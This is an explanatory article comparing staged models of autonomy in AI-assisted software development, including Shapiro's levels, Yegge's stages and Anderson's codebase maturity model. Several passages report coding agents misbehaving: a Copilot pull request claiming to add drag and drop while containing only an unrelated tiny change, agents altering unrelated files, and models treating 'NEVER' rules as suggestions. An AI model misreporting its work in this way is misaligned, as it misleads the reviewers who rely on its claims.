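# Levels of autonomy in AI-assisted software development, and the move from one coding agent to many

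## Coding agents and the two older kinds of scale

In AI-assisted software development, a language model does part of the work of writing, testing and changing programs. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, including program code, and produces more of it. Some programmers let a model finish the line they are typing, while some teams let groups of AI agents write, test and merge code with nobody watching. The more independent tools have spread quickly. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) searched 128,018 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub for traces of coding agents and estimated that between 22% and 29% had adopted them by February 2026, roughly a year after the tools became practical products.

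Since 2025, practitioners and researchers have proposed staged models, which rank these ways of working in steps. Most of these models use the word "autonomous", which can mean several things. A team that says its AI works autonomously may mean that nobody approves the AI's edits one by one, that nobody reads the finished code at all, or that the team has built tests and safeguards so good that nobody needs to read it. The example of a single bug report handled under four ways of working makes the difference easier to see.

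### One bug report, handled four ways

Suppose customers of a small online shop complain that the second page of the catalogue skips a product. The code that divides the catalogue into pages counts one place too far. The shop keeps its code in a repository, a collection of files with a record of every change. The repository also contains automated tests, short programs that run parts of the code and check the results. One of them fails because of the bug.

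With autocomplete, the programmer does nearly everything. The programmer reads the complaint, finds the right file and starts to retype the faulty line, and the model suggests how the line might continue. The code editor usually chooses which surrounding code the model sees, and the model cannot look for more. The programmer accepts or rejects the suggestion and runs the tests.

Robbes and colleagues define a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop, with access to tools, to complete a goal. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) separates the agent into two parts: the model, which takes in text and returns text and "never acts on its own", and the harness, the ordinary software around it. To fix a bug, for example, the harness sends the model the bug report and a list of tools. The model might reply with a request to open a file. The harness opens it, adds the contents to the history of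 the exchange and sends the history back. This repeats until the model replies without requesting a tool, and the harness passes that reply to the user as the final answer.

The basic mechanism involves little more than that. Valente (2026), in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*, built a small teaching agent called Ark, whose central loop takes 18 lines of code. Ark's model can list, read and search files, run the tests, and finish by proposing a change. Valente tried Ark on ten small jobs in the code of an imaginary shop. One was this kind of paging error, which Ark fixed in 18 seconds with six tool calls.

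The harness matters partly because the model retains nothing from one request to the next. The harness must resend all the information the model needs, and that information must fit into the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. *Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) describes how whole files, search results, failed commands and long test logs take up that space. Harnesses handle the limit in different ways. Ark's harness sends a short summary of the work so far plus the four most recent steps. The simplest harness in *Same Model, Different Harness* sends the entire growing history and stops the run when the window is full, even if the repair is only half done.

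A supervised agent works under a programmer who stays at the keyboard. The harness requires the programmer's approval before the agent edits a file or runs a command, and the programmer can interrupt at any point. Many agents also offer a planning mode, in which they can read the repository and propose a repair but not change anything. At this level, the agent finds the faulty line and writes the new one, while the programmer checks each step.

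To turn this into an unattended agent, the programmer only has to change a setting so that the harness accepts every action the model requests. The agent can also start automatically. Software teams commonly use continuous integration, a service that builds the program and runs its tests whenever somebody submits a change. InfoQ's *QCon London AI Coding State of the Game* (2026), a report of a talk by the Thoughtworks engineer Birgitta Böckeler, describes agents that run directly from such a service. The agent picks up the complaint, repairs the paging code and opens a pull request, which is a proposed change that a team checks before merging it into the main code. A person may first look at the work at this point, or may never look at it if the team lets changes merge automatically once the tests pass.

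Much then depends on the tests. Another of Valente's ten jobs was to make the shop reject orders that lacked a customer or products. Ark's repair passed every test that the agent could see, but it failed with the wrong kind of error when a customer's record had no identification number. Only tests that Valente had hidden from the agent exposed the mistake. Valente ran each job once, with one small model, so the result is only weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes. It does show how a faulty change can get through when nobody reads the code and the tests miss the relevant case.

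Suppose ten complaints arrive on the same morning. The programmer could open a separate session for each, but Böckeler recalled "typing the wrong thing into the wrong session" when working with parallel sessions. Agents that edit the same folder can also overwrite each other's files, so developers give each agent a worktree, a separate working copy of the repository. An orchestrator, which is a program or another agent, decides which agent does what and tracks the work.

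*The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026) describes one such arrangement, Hive, in which a supervising agent coordinates others with set roles such as scanner and reviewer. The agents claim tasks in a shared work ledger so that two of them do not repair the same bug. In the shop, one agent might confirm that the paging complaint is a real bug, another might repair it in its own worktree, and a third might review the repair before the system merges it. The programmer would set the rules beforehand and look over the results afterwards.

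Over the four versions of the story, the programmer has moved further from the code, and the shop has come to need more equipment, including reliable tests, continuous integration, separate worktrees and a ledger. These two changes need not happen together. Robbes and colleagues remark that the people who let an agent act without asking are either "particularly trusting users" or careful developers who have closed off the agent's working environment and written extensive tests. Both groups give the agent the same autonomy, in the sense of how much it does, and may decide, before a person checks or approves, but the careful developers have built far more around it.

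Long before coding agents existed, engineers had scales for both of these things, and today's staged models borrow from them heavily.

### Ranking who does the task and who watches

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a human operator and a computer in the remote control of undersea vehicles. At the bottom level the human makes and carries out every decision, and at the top the computer acts alone and informs the human only if it decides to.

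The best-known scale of this type is for cars. The engineering body SAE International first issued it in 2014, and the current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The table below takes the names of the six levels from that edition and the division of work from *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language summary by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

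| Level | Name | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or steps in for a moment | Drives and monitors |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Drives and monitors |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Drives, until it can no longer operate | Takes over on request |
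| 4 | High driving automation | Drives, within limited areas | Rides |
| 5 | Full driving automation | Drives on all roads, in all conditions | Rides |

The largest break comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system may handle the steering and the pedals, but the person remains fully responsible for driving and has to keep watching. At Level 3 the system does all of the driving, and the person only has to be available.

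Some details of the definition matter for how software authors later used it. SAE International assigns a level to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can operate at Level 2 on the motorway and at Level 0 ten minutes later. The roles are those the designers intended, so a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver, despite neglecting it. The levels are also descriptive. They do not prescribe the order in which manufacturers introduce features, and a higher level does not mean higher quality.

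Several software scales copy this pattern openly. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs each of its six levels with a driving level. Level 0 is a programmer typing into a plain editor, and Level 5 is a system that could take an instruction as loose as "ensure all our systems are robust" and work out what to do in any technical field. The paper describes agents such as Claude Code and Codex as aiming for Level 3, where a person supplies a technical goal and the agent turns it into a detailed plan of changes. Willison (2026), in *The Five Levels*, summarises a scale by the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro that was also inspired by driving levels. It runs from "spicy autocomplete" to a "dark software factory" that turns specifications into software with no need for people inside.

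The 1978 scale is also still in use. In *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026), Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, a group based mainly at Tampere University, match their own five levels to Sheridan and Verplank's ten. Their lowest level, a passive tool, corresponds to the bottom step of the older scale. Their highest, an agent that may start new tasks and rearrange how the team works together, corresponds to the top three steps.

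### Ranking what an organisation has built

The other tradition comes from the management of software projects. In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University began work on a way to assess the firms that wrote software for the US government, at the government's request. The outcome was the Capability Maturity Model, or CMM. Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, explain that it ranks an organisation's software process, meaning the activities, methods and practices that people use to develop and maintain software. It has five levels:

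1. Initial: people improvise, and success depends on individual effort.
2. Repeatable: managers track cost, schedule and functions well enough to repeat earlier successes on similar projects.
3. Defined: the organisation has written down a standard process, and every project uses an approved version of it.
4. Managed: the organisation measures its process and the quality of its products, and uses the figures to control both.
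5. Optimizing: the organisation keeps improving its process, guided by those measurements and by trials of new ideas.

Above Level 1, each level consists of several "key process areas" with goals attached. Level 2, for instance, includes managing requirements and planning projects. An organisation reaches a level only when it meets every goal in every area. Paulk and colleagues estimated that the move from Level 1 to Level 2 could take several years, and each later move around two.

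The model's central rule is that each level depends on the one below. Paulk and colleagues call skipping levels "counterproductive". They argue that an organisation that starts measuring (Level 4) before it has a standard process (Level 3) will collect figures that mean little when compared, because its projects all work differently. Likewise, a team that adopts a careful engineering process before it learns to manage a schedule will drop the process when the deadline gets close. An organisation may still adopt single practices from higher levels, such as having colleagues review each other's code, but Paulk and colleagues hold that these practices cannot reach their full potential until the lower levels are in place.

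A maturity model here means a series of stages, each of which needs the practices of the one before. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, credit the CMM and its successor, CMMI, with setting the usual template of about five levels along a single line. Others have since applied the template to software operations, data and AI. Critics have objected since the 1990s that organisations seldom progress so neatly.

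### Where modern models mix the two

A driving level describes how a machine and a person divide a task, while a maturity level describes what an organisation has built and would still have if its best people left. Either can be high while the other is low. The shop's programmer could install an agent in an afternoon, let it accept and merge everything, and rank near the top of a scale modelled on driving. The shop would still be at Level 1 of the CMM if it had no settled way of running its projects. A bank with a documented and closely measured process might be at Level 4 of the CMM and forbid its agents to change any file without approval.

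Under the CMM, an organisation must pass through the levels in sequence, and Paulk and colleagues expect its costs to fall and its results to become more predictable as it moves up. The driving levels involve no required sequence and no expected improvement. Anyone who claims that teams must climb an automation scale step by step, or that they will do better work at higher levels, therefore needs to argue for that separately.

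Modern staged models often combine the two kinds of scale. Shapiro's levels rank how much of the work a person has handed over, but Shapiro also presents them as a path that organisations follow. Another post titled *The Five Levels* quotes Shapiro's remark that dozens of companies had each "moved through five clear tiers of automation".

Anderson starts from the opposite side, with a model inspired by CMMI that forbids skipping levels and defines each one by the tests, measurements and other feedback in a codebase. "Autonomy is an output of maturity, not a definition of it", Anderson writes. Yet the top level is called "Fully Autonomous". It requires extra equipment, including a work ledger and a supervising agent. But Anderson draws the line between Levels 5 and 6 where the system stops waiting for a human to approve its changes, a criterion that would fit just as well in a driving scale.

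*Soei* (2026) deliberately combines the two kinds of scale. Its five levels are permissions, ranging from only suggesting code to merging and releasing it unattended. An agent gets each permission for one class of task at a time, once its recorded results meet a set standard, and loses it if the results get worse.

The same level number therefore means different things in different models. Level 4 in Hassan and colleagues' scheme is an agent that can look after one technical field on its own. Anderson's Level 4 is a codebase that adjusts some of its own settings in response to measurements, and Level 4 in *Soei* is permission to release software without anyone approving it first.

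## Stages defined by how far the human steps back

Two models from January 2026 rank AI-assisted development mainly by which parts of the work a person has given up. Dan Shapiro's scale runs from Level 0 to Level 5. Steve Yegge, a programmer who spent decades at Amazon and Google, lists eight stages.

The argument for ranking levels this way is that they mark changes in the developer's job. Better autocomplete lets a programmer do the same job somewhat faster. The opening of Shapiro's post makes this point about people who use ChatGPT only to write short search patterns: "You're just typing faster." The job changes when the programmer stops writing code and only reads it, and it changes again when the reading stops.

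Some evidence supports the first of these changes. Fowler (2026) reports in *Fragments* that Annie Vella studied how 158 professional software engineers used AI and found that their effort had moved from creating things to verifying them. Vella calls the new work of directing the AI, judging its output and correcting it "supervisory engineering". The research ended in April 2025, before a large improvement in the models, so it supports the lower steps of these ladders better than the upper ones.

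Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that the human's role deserves its own scale, separate from any scale of the AI's ability. They define autonomy as how far developers design an agent to work without its user. Their five levels are five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. To show that the role can change while the agent's ability stays the same, they keep the model, tools and request fixed in one example. The request is for a study of how generative AI has affected the US economy. An operator plans the research, and the agent suggests search terms. A collaborator edits the agent's plan and keeps some of the tasks. A consultant can only comment while the agent plans and does the work.

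*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to programming. It defines six levels by what the agent may do without permission and what a human must still approve. The human approves every suggestion at the bottom level, then each fragment of code, each set of changes, individual risky commands, and the finished result. At the top level the human approves only the policies that govern the agent and exceptions to them. The paper identifies two steps that matter for security. A flaw can damage the developer's own machine once the agent runs commands itself, and it can reach shared systems before anyone has reviewed the code once the human checks only the finished result.

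A single ladder is also easy to use. In *The Map I Didn't Know I Needed*, from the newsletter The Level 5 Engineer, a tech lead with almost a decade of experience recalls thinking they were "using AI effectively". After watching videos about Shapiro's levels by the AI strategist Nate B. Jones, they worked out that they were at Level 2, or perhaps Level 3 in a good week. A more careful scheme with several scores might not have had that effect.

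### Shapiro's levels

The table combines Willison's summary of Shapiro's levels with the fuller paraphrase in The Level 5 Engineer. Levels 1 to 4 are named after the jobs the AI does.

| Level | Who writes the code | Who reviews it | What the person is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, spicy autocomplete | The person, with suggestions or pasted snippets | The person | Programming, as before |
| 1, coding intern | Mostly the person; the AI does boilerplate and small separate tasks | The person, in full | Programming, minus some chores |
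| 2, junior developer | The person and the AI, as a pair | The person, line by line | The more interesting parts of programming |
| 3, developer | Mostly the AI | The person, full time | Reviewing code |
| 4, engineering team | The agents | Tests; the person checks whether they passed | Writing specifications and managing the work |
| 5, dark software factory | The agents | Nobody reads it | Designing the system that builds and proves the software |

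The developer largely stops writing code at Level 3 and stops reading it at Level 4. The Level 5 Engineer describes Level 3 as the place where almost everyone stops, because it feels like the ceiling. Many people also enjoy it less than Level 2, because there is more overhead and they spend the day reading diffs. Shapiro puts himself at Level 4, where the developer argues over a specification, leaves the agents alone for 12 hours, and then checks whether the tests passed.

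Levels 4 and 5 differ less, since no one reads the code at either. At Level 4 a person still works on the plans and manages the project, while at Level 5 everything between the specification and the finished program is, in Shapiro's words, "a black box". Level 5 is named after a factory of the robot maker Fanuc, where robots can work with the lights off.

Willison visited a team of this kind at the software company StrongDM, where nobody looks at the code. Much of the agents' work goes into tests, tools, demonstrations and simulations of the other systems the software interacts with. The people look for new ways to make the agents more effective and to show that the product works. Willison found the results "very convincing" and noted that some of the team had over 20 years' experience with systems that must not fail. His account is an expert's opinion of a demonstration and includes no count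 of defects, but it describes a definite job for the person at Level 5.

A dark factory can also be small. Shapiro, in *Dark Factories*, reduces the method to a loop: write a plan, check it and try again until it is right, then do the same with the code. Shapiro's own version, Trycycle, is a set of plain-English instructions for an ordinary coding agent. One night it ran for almost eight hours and added six features to a program.

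### Yegge's eight stages

Yegge published his list with the launch of Gas Town, an orchestrator he had built. In Fowler's summary, the stages are:

1. Little or no AI, perhaps code completion and the odd question to a chatbot.
2. A coding agent in a sidebar of the code editor, which asks permission before it uses a tool.
3. The same agent with the permission requests switched off.
4. An agent that fills most of the screen, while the programmer sees code mainly as lists of changes.
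5. One agent at the command line, outside the editor. The changes scroll past, and the programmer may or may not look.
6. Three to five agents in parallel.
7. Ten or more agents, which the programmer manages by hand.
8. An orchestrator, which the programmer builds to manage the agents.

At Stage 6, the programmer goes from running one agent to running several, which Yegge attributes to boredom. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *From IDEs to AI Agents with Steve Yegge* (2026), he describes a programmer who has nothing to do while an agent works and so starts another. With enough agents running, one has always just finished and is waiting for instructions, so the programmer can no longer leave. This goes wrong at Stage 7. Yegge gave an instruction to the wrong agent, which carried out a big project inside an unrelated one, and he had to clean up. He began to ask whether Claude Code, a coding agent,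 could run other copies of itself, which is the step to Stage 8.

Yet Yegge puts the most important change earlier, at Stage 5, when the programmer closes the editor for good. When an audience member asked why anyone should do that, he replied, "Code is a liquid. You spray it through hoses," according to O'Reilly's *Steve Yegge Wants You to Stop Looking at Your Code*. He argued that a programmer who stops to read the code is like a racing driver who parks to inspect the engine while everyone else goes past.

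From Stage 2 to Stage 5 of the list, the programmer uses only one agent, and the stages differ in how closely the programmer watches it. Yegge explained Stage 3 to The Pragmatic Engineer with the words "Your trust is going up". Stages 6 to 8 differ in how many agents a person runs and how they are connected. *The 8 Stages of AI Coding* (Adi, 2026) says the ladder as a whole is about the number and connection of agents and has nothing to do with trust, but this is a fair description only of Stages 6 to 8.

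### Two developers in opposite orders

Suppose the online shop with the paging bug employs two developers, Nadia and Tom. Nadia runs six agents at the command line, each in its own worktree. She lets them work without asking her permission, but she reads every change before she merges it. Tom runs one agent. He describes what he wants, checks that the tests pass and that the shop works, and never opens the code.

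On Yegge's list, Nadia is at Stage 6 and Tom is at Stage 5. On Shapiro's scale, Nadia is at Level 3 because she reviews code full time, however many agents she has. Tom is at Level 4, or at Level 5 if he also stops managing the work between the specification and the result. Nadia is therefore ahead of Tom on Yegge's list but behind him on Shapiro's scale, though both supposedly measure progress towards autonomous development.

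The academic scale of Hassan and colleagues gives a third answer. It ranks systems by how broad an instruction they can turn into work. At Level 1 the system suggests the next few words of code from an edit in progress, and at Level 2 it writes a function from its description. A Level 4 system could take on a standing duty, such as keeping the payment service reliable, and set its own technical goals. Nadia and Tom are both at Level 3 because they give an agent a technical goal and let it plan the changes.

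The table applies the three sets of definitions to the same ways of working.

| Way of working | Shapiro | Yegge | Hassan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person types everything in a plain editor | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A model completes the line being typed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A model writes a function from a description, and the person reads it | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Nadia: six agents, every change read | 3 | 6 | 3 |
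| Tom: one agent, nothing read | 4 or 5 | 5 | 3 |
| An orchestrator runs many agents, and a person reads every change | 3 | 8 | 3 |
| An agent sets its own goals within one technical field | No separate level | No separate stage | 4 |

Hassan and colleagues get this result because they separate agency from autonomy. They define agency as the ability to act and carry out plans for a given goal, and autonomy as the ability to form the goals. A dark factory that waits for people to write its specifications would have a great deal of agency and little autonomy, even if nobody read the code. They don't use "autonomy" quite consistently, because later in the paper it means forming the plan for a goal that a person supplies, which many current agents do. Feng and colleagues define the terms differently. In their example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low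 agency and high autonomy.

A single ladder still has some merit. Six agents can easily produce more code than one person can read, so a developer who keeps adding agents will probably read less and less. In Yegge's sequence, developers read less of the code by Stage 5, just before they add a second agent. If most people add agents and read less at the same time, one ladder will describe them well enough, and Nadia will be a rare case who either cuts down on agents or gives up reading.

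Tom's position is harder to explain away, because real developers come close to it. In *Software 2.0*, Stannard describes ShellSyntaxTree, a program that analyses the structure of typed computer commands, which he has used in production for months while rarely reviewing its code. But he adds that this depends on three properties that most projects lack. His rank would therefore change if he switched to a project without them, even with the same agent and habits of mind. Addy Osmani, another engineer who writes about coding agents, has proposed a scheme with two axes.

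### What the two ladders rest on

Shapiro's evidence is his impression that dozens of companies had all moved through the same tiers. His remark, as quoted in another post titled *The Five Levels*, includes no company names and no explanation of how he assigned companies to tiers. Anderson, who is promoting a competing model, classes Shapiro's as conceptual, with no validated case study. That seems right, although a documented, consistent pattern across dozens of companies would be stronger evidence than Anderson's single project.

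Yegge's evidence is mostly his own practice. He told The Pragmatic Engineer that he first drew the levels on a board for a large group in Australia, because he could see that they were working in different ways. Some had their editors open, some had an agent in a narrow strip and some had one across the whole screen. Other people's habits therefore informed the lower stages, but his account of the upper stages is about himself. In August 2026 he wrote, in a passage that Willison quotes, that he had only ever used Gas Town to build Gas Town, so his own experience offers little support for using Stage 8 to build anything else.

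His two estimates of where everyone else stands are also rough, and neither comes with survey data. According to the podcast's summary, 70% of engineers are stuck on the lower levels. Elsewhere, Willison quotes him as dividing most of the industry into 20% who are expert users of agents, 60% who use chat-style tools and 20% who refuse AI altogether.

Other lists drawn from experience divide the stages differently. Fowler compares Yegge's list with another eight-level one, by Bassim Eledath. It also starts with code completion and ends with teams of agents, but four of its middle levels concern what a developer gives the agent to work with, such as context, tools and a better harness, for which Yegge has no stages. *The Agent Coding Maturity Curve*, written by Pack and published by Salesforce's engineering group, has nine stages and draws on conversations with nearly one hundred developers,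 the widest stated basis of these lists. Pack says that people may go through the stages in different orders and that some stages overlap. Observers of the same industry find six, eight and nine steps in different places, so the steps probably depend a good deal on the observer. Fowler doubts that either of the eight-level lists is entirely accurate but calls them "reasonable frameworks" for seeing how differently people use AI.

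### Templeton's objection from driving

Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars who worked on Google's early project, is a long-standing critic of the driving levels that Shapiro borrowed. He objected to them soon after US regulators issued a version in 2013. In *A Critique of NHTSA and SAE "Levels" of self-driving*, he argues that numbering the levels leads people to expect each one to arrive after the one below and to include everything in it. Some of the official recommendations would have allowed Level 3 vehicles and barred Level 4. But a Level 4 vehicle was already on sale in January 2014, a slow campus shuttle called the Navia that had no steering wheel.

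Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE’s “levels” of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths* (2018), also by Templeton, traces the mistake to defining the levels by what the human does in the car. It compares this to classifying the first cars by what the horse did, which is how they came to be called "horseless carriages". The levels made driver assistance look like an early form of self-driving, when most companies outside the car industry had gone straight to self-driving and used little of the older technology. Level 4 did reach the market years before Audi announced a Level 3 car, but Templeton goes too far when he writes that there was "no ordering at all", since his earlier critique mentions basic Level 2 products on sale alongside the shuttle.

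Part of this criticism applies poorly to software. A driver-assistance system and a driverless shuttle are different machines, whereas Jha and colleagues note that the same coding agent can work under close approval or unattended in the cloud. A developer can therefore move up by changing a setting. But StrongDM's simulations and demonstrations differ in kind from code review, and a team could spend years getting better at review without building any.

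Templeton's alternative applies better to software. He would describe a car by where it can safely operate and how much attention it needs there, as in "Eyes Free on the Highway". Stannard's practice can be described the same way. He doesn't read the code for one narrow program with the right properties, so calling him a Level 5 developer in general would be misleading.

Defenders of these scales usually reply that they can be a useful vocabulary even if they predict nothing. Templeton partly agrees, granting that people "crave a taxonomy", and would keep one for discussion as long as it stays out of the law. Partly at his urging, SAE International added a statement that its numbers do not imply an order. Shapiro and Yegge could say the same of their numbers, and developers who know the levels can explain their working habits to each other faster.

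Shapiro and Yegge both use their levels for more than naming stages. Shapiro praises the driving levels as a "common language for both where things were, and where things were going". Yegge says he drew his chart "just to show what's going on", but he also told The Pragmatic Engineer that excellent engineers who stay at the first two levels are going to get fired. The newsletter The Level 5 Engineer is named after the level its author hopes to reach.

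## Stages defined by the tests and feedback around the code

Nadia and Tom, the two developers at the online shop, rank differently on Shapiro's and Yegge's lists because they supervise their agents in different ways. They have the same rank on the AI Codebase Maturity Model, which Andy Anderson of IBM Research published in April 2026, because it ranks repositories and they share one.

Anderson objects that scales like Shapiro's measure "the degree of human absence", which a developer can raise by changing a setting. In the rival model, a team reaches a higher stage only when it adds a feedback mechanism, a way to return information about the agents' work to the agents or the people who direct them. Examples are tests and a record of which changes people rejected. More autonomy is supposed to follow because people have less to check.

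In *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence*, James Phoenix, a developer who works on his own systems and on clients' code, argues for much the same view but keeps Shapiro's levels. He compares coding agents to Waymo's driverless cars, which operate on mapped streets with remote operators standing by. The cars improved, but in his view the prepared surroundings allowed Waymo to remove the driver. Likewise, a developer reviewing changes from five agents can only sample them, which is safe if automatic checks catch most of the mistakes. A developer who leaves the agents alone overnight needs tests that completely define a finished job.

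Phoenix also reports that he works at Shapiro's Level 4 on his own infrastructure, which has strict automatic checks, but drops immediately to Level 2 in an old client codebase with unreliable tests: "Same developer. Same model. Same week." This is one person's recollection, and he gives no figures. He also presumably knows his own code better than a client's, which would make him readier to trust an agent with it. Still, the comparison holds the developer and the model fixed, which isn't possible in Anderson's much longer case study.

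### The five levels

Anderson drew the levels from experience building KubeStellar Console, a web dashboard for managing several Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run programs together). The table summarises the original model's five levels.

| Level | Feedback | What prompts the next move | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Assisted | None that outlasts a session | The developer keeps making the same corrections | Blaming the tool for not understanding the codebase |
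| 2, Instructed | From people to agents, through instruction files | Nobody can tell how well the agents are doing | Instruction files that keep growing and contradict themselves |
| 3, Measured | In both directions, with a person reading the results | The figures already make the right response obvious | Dashboards full of figures that nobody acts on |
| 4, Adaptive | The system responds to its own measurements | Tests, settings and workflows now decide most of what happens | The system pursues a measure that has drifted from what users want |
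| 5, Self-Sustaining | Several connected loops, some of which improve the others | A wish to run several agents as one system (Level 6) | People stop governing the system because it runs without them |

Work on the dashboard began in mid-December 2025 with one person and two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot. In CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), Anderson recalls that jobs that would have taken three days took two hours. After about two weeks, however, builds broke, the agents changed unrelated files, and each fix damaged something else. Every session also began with no memory of earlier decisions, so the same structural mistakes came back daily. Anderson nearly gave up on the approach.

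The remedy at Level 2 was a file of instructions that the agents read at the start of each session. At first it mostly listed things to stop doing, such as altering other people's "cards", the panels that make up the dashboard. A later guide to writing cards covered about 90% of the reasons Anderson had been rejecting the agents' work, and the old mistakes stopped recurring. However, KubeStellar's *hive*, the documentation for Anderson's multi-agent system Hive, warns that language models treat "NEVER" rules as suggestions, and Hive moves such decisions into ordinary scripts.

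Anderson considers Level 3 the turning point and testing the project's most important investment. Instructions had already made the agents consistent, but Anderson says that only the tests made them trustworthy. Over four weeks the repository gained 32 sets of nightly tests, covering areas such as speed, accessibility, translation and page appearance. Together, the project's tests ran 91% of the code. The project also checked every hour for errors that users had run into, and began recording in a file how many of the agents' pull requests were merged.

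At Level 4, programs began to act on these measurements without waiting for a person. If the hourly check found a burst of errors, it opened an issue, and an agent started on a repair. Another loop sorted new issues in four repositories every 15 minutes, and a third checked every minute whether the latest changes had built correctly. By Anderson's count, the repository eventually contained 33 feedback loops, each built to solve a particular problem.

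By Level 5, an issue that a user filed at 2 a.m. could have a tested repair ready for review by 6 a.m. The system could also reject a mistaken complaint. In April a user reported that the dashboard marked a cluster as healthy although some of the programs on it could not start. Within ten minutes, before any person had looked, the system replied that the label describes the machines, not the programs on them. Anderson says an agent could find this design decision because the tests, code and documentation all recorded it.

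### A test that passes 85% of the time

CNCF's account describes a test of drag and drop on a dashboard that passed about 85% of the time, because it sometimes checked the page before an animation had finished. In a human team, a "flaky" test like this is a nuisance, because someone has to recognise the problem and rerun the test. The account describes it as a disaster once test results decided which changes could merge.

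The test blocks a good change 15% of the time. If the project had ten such tests, each failing independently, a good change would pass all ten only about 20% of the time.

Anderson adds that the test randomly let bad changes through. A test that sometimes fails on good code does not by itself pass bad code, but the usual fix is to rerun it, and each rerun gives bad code another chance to pass. If the system allows three attempts, a good change fails all three only 0.3% of the time, but a faulty change that breaks dragging on half of all attempts would get through about 80% of the time.

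A person can also guess that a failure is meaningless, but an agent working alone has little besides the tests to judge by when deciding whether it has improved the program, so it may try to fix code that was correct. Anderson spent three days fixing this one test, which seems reasonable given how many merges depended on it.

### How the tuning file steers the work

The same reliance on measurement is clearest in a file called auto-qa-tuning.json, which turns the record of past merges into decisions about future work. The loop has four steps:

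1. Four times a day, an automatic quality check goes through the code and opens an issue for each problem it finds, such as text on the dashboard that nobody has prepared for translation.
2. An agent writes a pull request for the issue.
3. The file records, for that category of work, whether the pull request ended in a merge or in rejection.
4. The system works out the share of merges in each category and adjusts a weight, which decides how much attention the quality check gives to that category in later rounds.

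Accessibility work, which makes the dashboard easier to use for people with disabilities, had an acceptance rate of 62%, so the system raised its weight to 0.93. Operator-related changes, which involve Kubernetes programs that manage other programs, had 11 merges and 129 rejections, an acceptance rate of about 8%. The system blocks any category below 20%, so it set the weight for operator work to zero. Anderson had not entered either preference by hand.

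The loop saved effort, since 129 rejected pull requests take up a good deal of computing and review. Level 4 has to follow Level 3 because a system can't adjust to acceptance rates that nobody has recorded. Any fault in the tests also affects the loop. For example, when a flaky test causes a good pull request to be rejected, the rejection counts against the whole category.

Once a category has a weight of zero, the check produces no new operator work, so the record that led to the block can't improve. A better model or better instructions might raise the acceptance rate to 50%, but nobody would find out unless a person reset the weight or the system kept making a few trial attempts.

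The other weakness is that an acceptance rate measures what agents do acceptably, which may differ from what users need. Operator faults may trouble users more than anything the accessibility checks find, yet the loop moves effort towards work that agents already do well. Anderson calls this kind of drift the typical failure of Level 4. The weekly self-analysis at Level 5 has a similar bias. Its advice that agents keep changes under 50 lines "for best acceptance rate" is sensible for most repairs but might discourage a larger change that the program needs.

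### 4,499 merged pull requests

Anderson's evidence for the model is about four months of work on this one project, which has a single maintainer. The repository had 4,499 merged pull requests by late April 2026. It was created on GitHub on 16 January, according to the index Ecosyste.ms, so the count leaves out the first month of development.

The first version of the paper reported 2,765 merges between 16 January and 8 April, or about 34 a day. The second version reported that the rate roughly doubled from 40 a day in March to 81 a day in April. That is a very large number of changes for one person working with agents, and it is good evidence that the loops can keep running at this volume. Anderson also reports that it typically takes about 30 minutes to fix a bug and 60 minutes to add a feature.

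It is harder to say how much of this work was useful. A pull request that fixes a fault from last week adds one to the total, just as a new feature does. The quality check also creates some of the work that the agents then complete. By 8 April it had opened 523 of the repository's 2,115 issues, about a quarter. Finding faults before users do is valuable, but the total would also rise if the check only became stricter.

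Anderson's acceptance rate of 81% for the period to 8 April needs the same care, because it combines very different rates. Copilot had 319 of its 812 pull requests merged, or 39%. The rate for everything else, including work by human contributors and by Claude Code, Anderson's main development tool, was about 95%. Many of the automatic workflows exist to monitor, restart and retry Copilot, so its 39% is probably a better guide than the overall 81% to how the agents did unattended. A low rate isn't necessarily a failure of the system, since some work should be rejected. Copilot once opened a pull request that claimed to add drag and drop but contained only a tiny change that didn't match the request, and it was closed eight minutes later.

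KubeStellar (2026) reported a much smaller number on a news page prepared in March, "over 90 PRs" for the previous two weeks. At the rates in Anderson's paper for around that time, 29 to 40 a day, two weeks would have brought at least 400. The page may cover only some kinds of pull request, or its author may have drafted it earlier than its date suggests. Anyone who wants to rely on the throughput figures should recount them from the repository's public history.

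### What made the merges rise

Anderson takes the rise in throughput as support for the levels, but the project also grew in other ways during the same months. The codebase got larger, which gave contributors more to repair and extend. More people joined, including interns from a mentoring scheme, and GitHub listed 24 contributors by April.

Anderson also became better at the job. One especially useful habit was asking an agent "Why didn't you catch this?" instead of telling it to fix the bug. The question tended to produce a new test or rule that prevented a whole class of similar bugs. This habit improved the feedback mechanisms, but it was also a skill that Anderson would have taken to any other project. With only one project and steady improvement throughout, there is no way to tell how much came from the feedback mechanisms and how much from Anderson's skill. CNCF's account rules out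 a better model as a cause, but only on Anderson's judgement.

Even the dates of the levels are uncertain. The paper's narrative places Level 3 in weeks 5 to 8 and Level 4 in weeks 9 to 12, counting from mid-December, but the stage labels beside the throughput figures differ by about a month. A month of high throughput could therefore belong to either of two consecutive levels.

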